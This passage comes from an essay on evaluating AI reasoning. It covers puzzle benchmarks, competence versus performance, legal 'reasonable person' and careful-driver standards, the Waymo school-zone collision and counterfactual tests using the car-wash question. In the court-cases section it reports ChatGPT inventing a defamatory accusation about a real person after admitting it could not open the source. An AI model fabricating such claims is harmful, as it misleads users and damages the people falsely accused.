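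However, a constant error rate cannot explain Apple's results. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it did so 98% of the time and each further move was equally reliable, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 85% of the time. Almost none of its attempts at that size were right, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

### Later tests

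In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without ever making an illegal move.

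Once the River Crossing puzzles were solvable, the same model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much a system has to work out.

Keeping track of the disks could be another obstacle. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed it by having models move one disk at a time through tool calls. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. The models, ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, began to fail at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated the same unsuccessful moves. With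 eight disks, this happened about 40% of the time. Random slips would not produce such loops. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and neither version was trained to reason at length.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a different program using the same kind of model solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The program made separate model calls for each move and chose the move by vote. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, it has about a 0.003% chance of completing the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle without a mistake. If five independent calls vote on each move, the chance rises to about 99%. If every call made the same mistake, voting would not prevent the loops that Su and colleagues saw.

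This affects the verdict because a single call may do as well as anyone could expect, even though the company chose a poor program by relying on it. If the system can run code, a short script is better still.

Newer models can solve harder puzzles before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved most kinds up to the fifth or sixth level, with Gemini 3 Pro close behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study, usually failed between the first and third levels on puzzles with many constraints or steps. All the models got furthest on puzzles with a repeating structure, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The two leading models date from 2025, so their scores may understate what the newest models can do.

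### Competence and performance

Lawsen and the Apple researchers agree that models can produce the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi but make mistakes when carrying it out at length. They disagree about whether those mistakes show an inability to reason.

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965 for a similar problem in linguistics. How well people use a language depends on their memory and attention as well as their knowledge of it. For example, English grammar allows "The dogs that the man whom the women know feeds are hungry", and even deeper nesting. Most people lose track after a level or two, which linguists attribute to limited memory rather than ignorance of English.

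In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a difference in scores may come from how researchers gave the test, so they should put people and machines under similar constraints before concluding that one lacks an ability.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction unevenly, using it to explain both lucky successes and unlucky failures in people, but almost only to discount successes in language models. For instance, linguists have dismissed models as capturing how people use language rather than what they know about it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this premature.

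Millière and Rathkopf call it auxiliary oversight to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They describe several other causes of failure:

- The task can demand something extra. Asked which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", a model may choose badly even though it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model completed a sentence about glow sticks and jars wrongly after a few internal steps but correctly after more.
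- Another process can interfere. A small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier kept disrupting its results until further training removed them.

They also object to mechanistic chauvinism, their term for dismissing a model's method merely because people use a different one. A model can add if its method works for any numbers, even if that method is unfamiliar.

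Some of the asymmetry is justified, because a model may have seen a test's answers in training, so its success can be weaker evidence of ability than a person's. But this is no reason to assume that its failures show a lack of ability.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Lawsen assumes that the ability is understanding the puzzle, which makes writing out 1,023 moves auxiliary. Shojaee and colleagues assume that it is carrying out long sequences of logical steps, so writing out the moves is part of the ability. More test runs cannot settle this, because which ability matters depends on what the user needs. A student who wants the puzzle explained needs the method, while an engineer whose robot arm will move the disks needs every move to be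 right.

### An unfair comparison and a fairer one

Researchers have also tested language models on nested sentences. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues compared how well people and models matched verbs to the right nouns, and people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Millière and Rathkopf consider the comparison unfair because only the people had the chance to learn what the researchers wanted.

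Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison in 2023, but put a few worked examples in the models' prompts to match the preparation the people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A few examples are not the same as training with feedback, and the models had read far more text than any person, but this comparison is still a much fairer test of the narrow question of whether models can follow nested grammar.

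A comparison can also be unfair when nobody has tested people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine tests of social and moral judgement and similar skills. The participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average, and 45% of the time on whether a remark was supportive. If researchers use such a test to measure how human-like a model is, the model can lose points for answering as most people do.

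### Can limits excuse anything?

One objection to judging systems by their limits is that any output can seem rational if we assume enough limits. Given its weights, its prompt and the random choice of tokens, a model could only have produced the answer it did. If we count all of those as limits, every answer is the best the model could have given. Less extreme excuses can be just as empty. For example, an assessor might blame one error on limited memory and the next, on a shorter problem, on unfamiliar wording. Resource-rational analysis faces the same criticism, because researchers can adjust how much effort they assume thinking takes until an error comes out as optimal.

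We must measure a limit independently of the output it is meant to excuse. The impossible river crossings meet this standard, since a mathematical proof shows that they have no solution, whatever any model answers. The token limit does not explain why trouble on the Tower of Hanoi started at seven or eight disks, because it predicts trouble only from 13. Nor does the burden of tracking the disks explain the failures of the two models that Su and colleagues tested, since removing that burden did not help.

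To judge the pharmacy's chatbot, an assessor could give it other lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 medicines, each with one dangerous pair, and allow the same time for each answer. If it finds the pair in 95% of the lists of 20, the length of the customer's list does not excuse the miss. If it finds the pair in only half of them, lists of that length are probably too long for it to check reliably in the time allowed, and the assessor can test this by allowing ten times as long. An assessor hardly needs such tests when the conclusion takes only one step of reasoning, as when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

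Even if the chatbot really couldn't check every pair, that would excuse missing one, but not confidently answering "yes, they're safe". It could have told the customer that it had not checked every combination. The pharmacy could have connected it to an ordinary interaction checker, which goes through 190 pairs in a fraction of a second.

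## Comparison with a careful and competent human

If a pharmacist told a customer, without checking, that his 20 medicines were safe to take together, a court would judge her by what a competent pharmacist would have done, even if she had done her best. Courts have made such comparisons for almost two centuries, and regulators now use them for self-driving cars. If the comparison also works for other AI systems, an assessor might not need to measure what each system could notice and work out.

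### The reasonable person

In English and American law, a person is negligent if she owes others a duty of care and takes less care than a reasonable person would in the same circumstances. The circumstances include what she could have known at the time, so to that extent the legal standard is evidence-relative. In 1947, a contaminated anaesthetic paralysed two patients at an English hospital. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks, a danger doctors did not yet know about. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found that the staff had not been negligent, and Lord Justice Denning warned against judging the accident with later knowledge.

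However, courts do not excuse a person for weighing the evidence badly. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The hay ignited and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal replied that people's judgement varies as much as the length of their feet, and held the farmer to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

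The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the usual justification in *The Common Law* (1881). A clumsy man's accidents harm his neighbours as much as a careless man's do, so the neighbours are entitled to expect ordinary care from both. This is a reason to make the farmer pay, but it does not show that he could have reasoned better.

Courts adjust the standard for some people. In *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two 15-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers when a ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one of them in one eye. The court compared the other girl with an ordinary 15-year-old, who would not have foreseen the injury, and found her not negligent. Courts hold experts to a stricter standard. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), English courts have compared doctors with competent members of their own specialty.

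Inexperience is no excuse for an adult who does something dangerous. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver on her third lesson hit a lamp post and injured her instructor, and the court held her to the standard of a competent driver. American courts generally hold children who drive cars or motorboats to the adult standard too. An AI system that a company puts on the road or in a pharmacy is more like the learner driver than the schoolgirl with the ruler, because someone chose to let it do a job in which mistakes hurt other people.

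### Careful and competent driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for approving self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a draft the Department for Transport published for consultation, proposes to set the standard at that level and no higher. It points out that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

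Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard was too low for machines with better sensors than ours. The department replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one could delay cars that would prevent injuries. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because there are too few self-driving cars in Britain to test it. The draft relies on behaviours instead, including predicting hazards and taking special care around children.

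UN Regulation 157 makes this comparison quantitative for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways without the driver's continuous control. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, provides two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. A collision counts as preventable if the modelled driver would have avoided it.

The first model covers a cut-in, where another car moves into the driver's lane ahead of her. The driver notices once the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. She takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which slows the car at 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). She brakes only if she would otherwise hit the other car within two seconds.

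If the human driver is travelling at 60 km/h and a car cuts in ahead at a steady 40 km/h, the gap between them closes by 5.56 metres per second.

| Stage | Time | Distance by which the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Brakes reaching full force | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

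A careful and competent driver can avoid the collision if the other car is 12 metres ahead when she notices it, but not if it is 9 metres ahead. The 1.15-second delay before she brakes allows for human limits, as theories of bounded rationality do.

The regulation also has a separate rule for the machine, which is stricter in this example. The machine must avoid a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed if the time left before a collision exceeds

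v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The time counts from the moment the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and the rule applies only if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Here the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. With exactly 0.72 seconds of warning, the gap was 8.5 metres when the movement became visible. From 9 metres, then, the machine must avoid a collision that the modelled human could not. UNECE itself expects that machines will be able to prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards.

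### Does the model drive like a careful person?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded thousands of volunteers driving. In each case a car had cut in and the real driver had braked in time. The researchers simulated each event without the driver's braking and let each model decide when to brake.

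The first model reacts only to the other car's position in its lane, and takes the same time to react however fast that car is moving sideways. It typically braked half a second later than the real driver and crashed in three of the events. The second model, which estimates where the two cars are heading, avoided every crash. It typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real driver, but it once braked for a car two lanes away.

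The volunteers were probably not unusually careful drivers. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group drove about as well as average or somewhat worse. If ordinary people avoided crashes that the first model did not, a company could use that model to excuse collisions that a competent driver would have prevented. The second model may err the other way by classifying a crash as preventable because the model braked at a slight movement that a careful person would reasonably have ignored.

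Both models leave out much of what makes a driver careful. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes the two models originally provided for the regulation as recreating the short-term behaviour of a driver reacting to an emergency, but a careful driver also avoids getting into emergencies. That difference mattered when a driverless taxi hit a child in California.

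### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the nearby elementary school and turned a corner. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the opening document from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries.

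Waymo claims, in a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, that its system detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind an SUV. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

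If these figures are right, the car reacted well. Assuming both drivers brake with the force in Regulation 157, starting to brake a little over a quarter of a second sooner accounts for the difference between 14 and 6 mph. Waymo had already argued that its system outperforms such a driver. The Robot Report says that when Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, a modelled driver who was always attentive prevented 62% of them and Waymo's system prevented 75%.

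But the comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects that companies call crashes unavoidable without considering how a careful driver would have responded to the risks around her.

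Waymo's own figures show how much the approach speed mattered. Braking with constant force over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. Since 16² is 256, a car that began braking at the same point from 16 mph would have almost stopped by the time it reached the child. For the modelled human, the reduction is only 17² − 14² = 93, so she would have needed to approach at about 10 mph to stop in time. These estimates are rough, because brakes take time to build up force and the child was moving. Still, driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes only nine seconds longer, so slowing down beside a school at drop-off time is an easy precaution.

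What the car could perceive before the child appeared therefore matters as much as how quickly it reacted afterwards. It had just stopped at the school, and unless something blocked its sensors, it could detect the double-parked vehicles and the people around them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video and show what the child was doing before emerging. If the car saw the child walk behind the SUV, it had a stronger reason to slow down.

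NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it kept to posted speed limits. Waymo's comparison and its fleet statistics do not answer these questions. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, but a system can be much safer than people overall and still approach a school too fast. On the published facts, the car braked better than a careful human could be expected to, but there is good reason to doubt that it should have been going fast enough to need such braking.

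### A reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), law professor Ryan Abbott proposed extending such comparisons to other machines. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Abbott argues that this discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. If a company shows that its system is safer than a reasonable person, he proposes that courts judge only whether the system's act was negligent, by comparing it with what a reasonable person would have done, without examining the system's design.

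Once safer machines are common, Abbott would reverse the comparison and judge people against a reasonable computer. A human driver who hit a child could then be negligent because a computer would have stopped in time, even if no person could have. This would give people a strong reason to let the machine drive, but it would abandon the idea that negligence means failing to do what a person could reasonably be expected to do.

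In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the problem that some legal rules depend on what a person intended or believed. An American politician who sues over a false statement, for example, must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If an AI system has no intentions, nobody could satisfy such a rule by proving the system's state of mind. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the system's conduct by objective standards, as courts do when they ask what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people and companies that use it responsible. In their view, a company should not owe less care when it replaces a human agent with a program.

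### Chatbots in court

Courts have so far mostly judged the companies behind chatbots rather than comparing the chatbots with people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

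In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. A journalist had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. The chatbot first replied that it could not open the link. When he tried again, it invented a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and what he already knew. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher would have, and no damages that Walters could recover.

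The ruling does not make the summary rational. ChatGPT had no access to the lawsuit and had just said so, so it had no grounds for accusing anyone. The court had to decide whether OpenAI should pay Walters, and a company can take reasonable care while its system still produces an unreasonable output.

In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. German courts can grant such an order without finding anyone at fault, so the court did not need to make a comparison with a careful speaker. In the same year, a federal judge in Florida let negligence and product liability claims against Character.AI proceed after the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court had decided how much care to require.

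### Better senses, less common sense

A self-driving car can watch every direction at once and is never distracted by a phone. If we held it only to a human standard, we would excuse it for hitting someone its sensors had detected but a human driver would have missed. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, does not give people that excuse. It treats unusual skill or knowledge as part of the circumstances, so someone who has it must take as much care as a reasonable person with the same skill or knowledge would.

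A company may also be at fault for not giving a system information that the system could easily have had. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand observed that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device. The owners of the pharmacy's chatbot could not defend leaving out an interaction checker merely by showing that other pharmacies did the same.

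The strongest argument for staying at the human level is that requiring more before approval can lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year, and machines that replaced them would cause 60. Waiting for machines that cause only 40 would mean 40 more deaths in each year of delay than if the first machines were already in use. That is a good reason to allow the first machines on the road, but it does not excuse one of them for failing to respond to a child it had detected.

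The human standard is harder to apply when a system lacks knowledge that almost everyone has. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a cat that had been under it for several seconds, while a woman crouched beside the car trying to coax the cat out. Critics said that a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. The car may have detected the woman but been unable to work out why someone would crouch there. If so, pulling away may have been the best decision its program could produce. The company should still be held to the human standard, as the learner driver was, because people near the car had no say in what it had learned.

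For some tasks it is unclear which human to compare the AI system with. A chatbot may read 200 pages of medical records and answer in ten seconds, which no pharmacist could do. A careful pharmacist would decline to answer if she had only ten seconds, but with an afternoon she would probably find the mention of warfarin on page 140. If the pharmacy invites customers to upload their records, the fair comparison is with the pharmacist who has an afternoon, and a chatbot that cannot match her should decline to answer.

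## Explaining an output by reasons or by statistical patterns

A pharmacist who reads on page 140 of a customer's file that the customer takes warfarin advises against ibuprofen for that reason. A chatbot may give the same advice because of the warfarin, or because texts about painkillers usually end with a warning. An assessor cannot tell which by comparing its advice with the pharmacist's, but can find out by asking the chatbot about a customer who takes only vitamin C. If it is following the pattern in the texts, it will give that customer the same warning.

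Explaining an output by reasons means citing something that supports it. For example, a chatbot advised against ibuprofen because the customer takes warfarin. Explaining an output by patterns means citing regularities in the training data or the wording of the prompt, without citing anything that supports the output. On this kind of explanation, the chatbot advised against ibuprofen because warnings usually follow questions about painkillers. A consideration is an operative reason if it affected the output because it bears on the question. The reason a system states in its answer or chain of thought may not be operative.

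### Reasons as causes

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked what connects a reason with the action it explains. On his account, a person's reason consists of a desire or other favourable attitude, together with a belief that the action will serve it. For example, a person's reason for flipping a switch might be that they want light and believe the switch will provide it. Many philosophers at the time held that such a reason makes the action intelligible but is not its cause.

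Davidson objected that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. Suppose a man skips lunch. He wants to lose weight, and he also wants to avoid a colleague in the canteen. Both desires are reasons to skip lunch. But if he would have eaten had the colleague been away, he did not skip lunch to lose weight. Davidson concluded that the reason a person acted for is the one that caused the action.

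Davidson later showed that causation alone is not enough. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason. A chatbot could go wrong in a similar way if the word "warfarin" triggered a warning merely because it sounds medical. It would then also warn the customer against taking her warfarin with water.

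### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. We can work from the voltages in its circuits, which he called the physical stance, or from its program, which he called the design stance. The third, the intentional stance, is usually quicker. We assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and work out what it ought to do. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

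In 1981, Ned Block raised a problem for such views by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of up to an hour and looks up each reply in a table. The intentional stance would predict its replies very well, yet Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because its programmers worked out every reply. Dennett and others answered that nobody could build the machine, since the table would need far too many entries. Still, the example suggests that both a system's answers and how it produces them matter.

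### Do language models have reasons?

On one view, language models have no reasons for their outputs. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a model stitches together pieces of language according to how often they occur together, without reference to their meaning. If so, every output can be explained only by statistical patterns.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from what models observably do, such as answering questions and making plans, and conclude that the best models have beliefs, desires and intentions. This approach is close to Dennett's, and it has a problem when the outputs do not fit one interpretation, as with the models that stated one year but used verbs that fitted another.

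A third position is that the answer depends on a model's internal structure. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that an internal state counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent with the model's other internal states, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce outputs. The last condition matters most here because a fact cannot be a model's reason for an output if the model does not use it. Gekhman and colleagues' probe could find correct answers inside models that never gave them.

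Researchers can sometimes check whether a model uses an intermediate step to reach its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the internal activity that represented Texas with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The answer therefore depended on which state the model represented, as the question required. Such methods still trace only part of what happens inside a model, and the same model may rely on a surface pattern for other questions. An assessor therefore does better to ask what produced a particular output than whether language models have reasons in general.

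### Can both explanations be true?

A complete statistical explanation of a language model's answer does not rule out a rational one. People often argue that a model cannot have answered for a reason because it only predicts the next token. But a complete physical account of the pharmacist's brain would describe cells and chemicals, not the risk of bleeding. If that ruled out explaining her advice by reasons, it would follow that nobody has ever acted for a reason.

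Both explanations can be true at once. A pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 displays 12 because of the currents in its circuits, and also because 7 plus 5 is 12, since engineers designed the circuits to produce correct sums. Davidson similarly held that each mental event is also a physical event and can be described either way. Jaegwon Kim objected that if the physical cause is sufficient, the reason seems to contribute nothing. This is a serious problem, but it applies equally to people and machines, so it doesn't justify treating them differently.

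Some pattern explanations do rule out reasons, however. If the chatbot warns everyone who asks about painkillers, it would have warned this customer even if the prompt had not mentioned warfarin, so the warfarin was not its reason. Saying that the chatbot predicted the next token does not rule out the warfarin as its reason, since a model may predict a warning because of the warfarin or regardless of it. An assessor can find out which by changing the prompt.

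### A counterfactual test

The test has three steps:

1. Remove the consideration that supports the answer, so that a different answer becomes correct, and leave everything else alone.
2. Restore it and change a cue that should not affect the answer.
3. Run each version many times and compare the two effects.

If a is the original answer, the effect of the consideration is P(a | present) − P(a | absent), and the effect of the cue is P(a | original cue) − P(a | changed cue). If the pharmacy's chatbot warns 96% of customers who mention warfarin and 94% of customers who mention vitamin C, the consideration has an effect of two percentage points. If the warnings drop from 96% to 60% when customers who take warfarin write "quick question" instead of "I'm worried", tone has an effect of 36 points, and a statistical pattern explains the warnings far better than the warfarin does.

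The test can mislead in two ways. First, if the customer also has a stomach ulcer, the chatbot should still warn her when the assessor deletes the warfarin, so the warfarin can seem not to matter. He therefore has to delete each reason separately and then both together. Second, a keyword alone can cause a large effect, as with the glass of water. To check for this, he can replace "warfarin" with "the tablets that stop my blood clotting". If the warfarin is an operative reason, the chatbot should still warn her.

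### *Embers of Autoregression*

Tom McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The letters alone determine the correct answer, so the likelihood of the hidden sentence should not matter. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. McCoy and colleagues attributed the difference to the model's training in predicting text.

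Their 2024 follow-up tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length. It did much better, but it still decoded about 92% of the most likely sentences and only 47% of the least likely. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The result still shows that one output can depend on both a reason and a pattern, since o1 could not have decoded so many messages without using the letters. Favouring likely sentences is not always irrational, since someone who decodes "the cat sat on the mzt" should suspect a slip. But a decoder that replaces odd sentences with ordinary ones will get the odd ones wrong.

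### The car-wash question

On February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted four chatbots' answers to a question about washing his car. The car wash was 50 metres away, and he asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, asked 53 models the question and had each choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 answered correctly on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. A polling company gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said "drive". Opper has a commercial interest in these results, because the report recommends a remedy that Opper sells, but it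 has published the data from every run.

The percentages don't show how many people or models understood the question. If 43% of the people knew the answer and the rest chose at random, 71.5% would have said "drive".

Most of the wrong answers came with a similar explanation, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. We can explain these answers by a statistical pattern, since text about short distances usually describes people walking. But a short distance is also a good reason to walk on most errands. The models' mistake was to treat it as decisive in a case where walking defeats the purpose of the trip.

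Two models, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, gave the right answer, to drive, for a bad reason. They argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. The same argument would apply to driving 50 metres to buy a newspaper. In ten further runs, Sonar wrote much the same essay each time but concluded that the user should walk. Since the argument appeared with both answers, it does not explain why Sonar gave one rather than the other.

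### Changing the distance and the errand

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, applied the counterfactual test to seven models with public weights. They asked about a car wash and a coffee shop, each at the same 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they compared the probabilities a model gave to "walk" and "drive".

If a model treats the car's presence as a requirement, distance should not affect its answer about the car wash. Distance had a large effect in all seven models. Their preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance along much the same curve as for the coffee shop, only lower. Qwen3-32B's scores give odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away. For a car wash at that distance, the odds were still about 130 to 1, and the model switched to driving only at two kilometres.

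The errand did affect the answer, since it cut the odds of the model recommending walking by a factor of more than 30. But the model weighed the errand against the distance, even though walking won't get the car washed, however short the distance. The need to bring the car may have been an operative reason that the model gave far too little weight.

One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, chose to drive in all six wordings of the original question, but its preference for walking also fell with distance. It was right because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small influence from the errand was enough to make it choose driving. In Opper's test, the same model was right once in ten runs.

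It is harder to tell whether the errand mattered because it was relevant to the question. When the errand was replacing a flat tyre, its effect on another model, Qwen3.5-27B, almost disappeared. This model may have been reacting to words such as "car wash" rather than to what the errands have in common. But this case is weak evidence, because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, as Li and colleagues recognise elsewhere in their study.

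The researchers also changed either the errand or the distance and compared the effects. For GPT-OSS-20B, the distance mattered 1.3 times as much as the errand when they blanked out the words, and almost 15 times as much when they substituted phrases with the opposite meaning, because "100 km away" is a bigger change than "buy a coffee". Any comparison of a consideration with a cue depends on the size of the edits in this way, so whole curves are more informative than a single pair of edits. The curves are also limited, because the models had to answer immediately, without writing a chain of thought.

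### Pairs that differ by a word

For models whose probabilities are not public, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one pair, the only difference is whether the user has to move a couch or a lamp. A couch requires the more demanding option, while for a lamp people prefer the easier one. The measure is the first half of the counterfactual test:

S = P(demanding option | needed) − P(demanding option | not needed)

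A model that always chose the demanding option would get every question right on an ordinary test of hidden requirements but score 0 here.

| | Chose it when needed | Chose it when not needed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

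(The last column uses unrounded figures.) Claude Opus 4.6 came first of ten models when the requirement applied but fourth on the paired measure. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. All ten models chose the demanding option when it was unnecessary more often than they missed a requirement. The exception was questions like the car wash, where something has to be at the destination. The models chose correctly on these 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other requirements. When the errand was to have new tyres put on a car across the street, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

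Some of the excess caution may be reasonable. Driving to collect a lamp wastes a little fuel, while walking to collect a couch wastes the whole trip. If a wasted trip is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary drive, a system should recommend driving whenever the chance of needing the car is above about 5%. But this does little to justify recommending the car when the model has just read that the object is a lamp. A low score shows that the requirement made too little difference to the answer, although a tendency to recommend driving may still serve the user better than a tendency to recommend walking.

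Assessors can over-apply a requirement too. GPT-5.4 graded the models' answers with a note of the hidden requirement for each pair. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in the versions where the requirement no longer applied. When it had only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes.

### Prompts that help and prompts that seem to

If a model has the relevant facts but does not use them, a different prompt may help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several system prompts. With no system prompt, it was never right. With a prompt stating that the user's car was parked in her driveway, it was right six times. With a prompt that instead told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in order, it was right 17 times. The model described the task as getting the car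 to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

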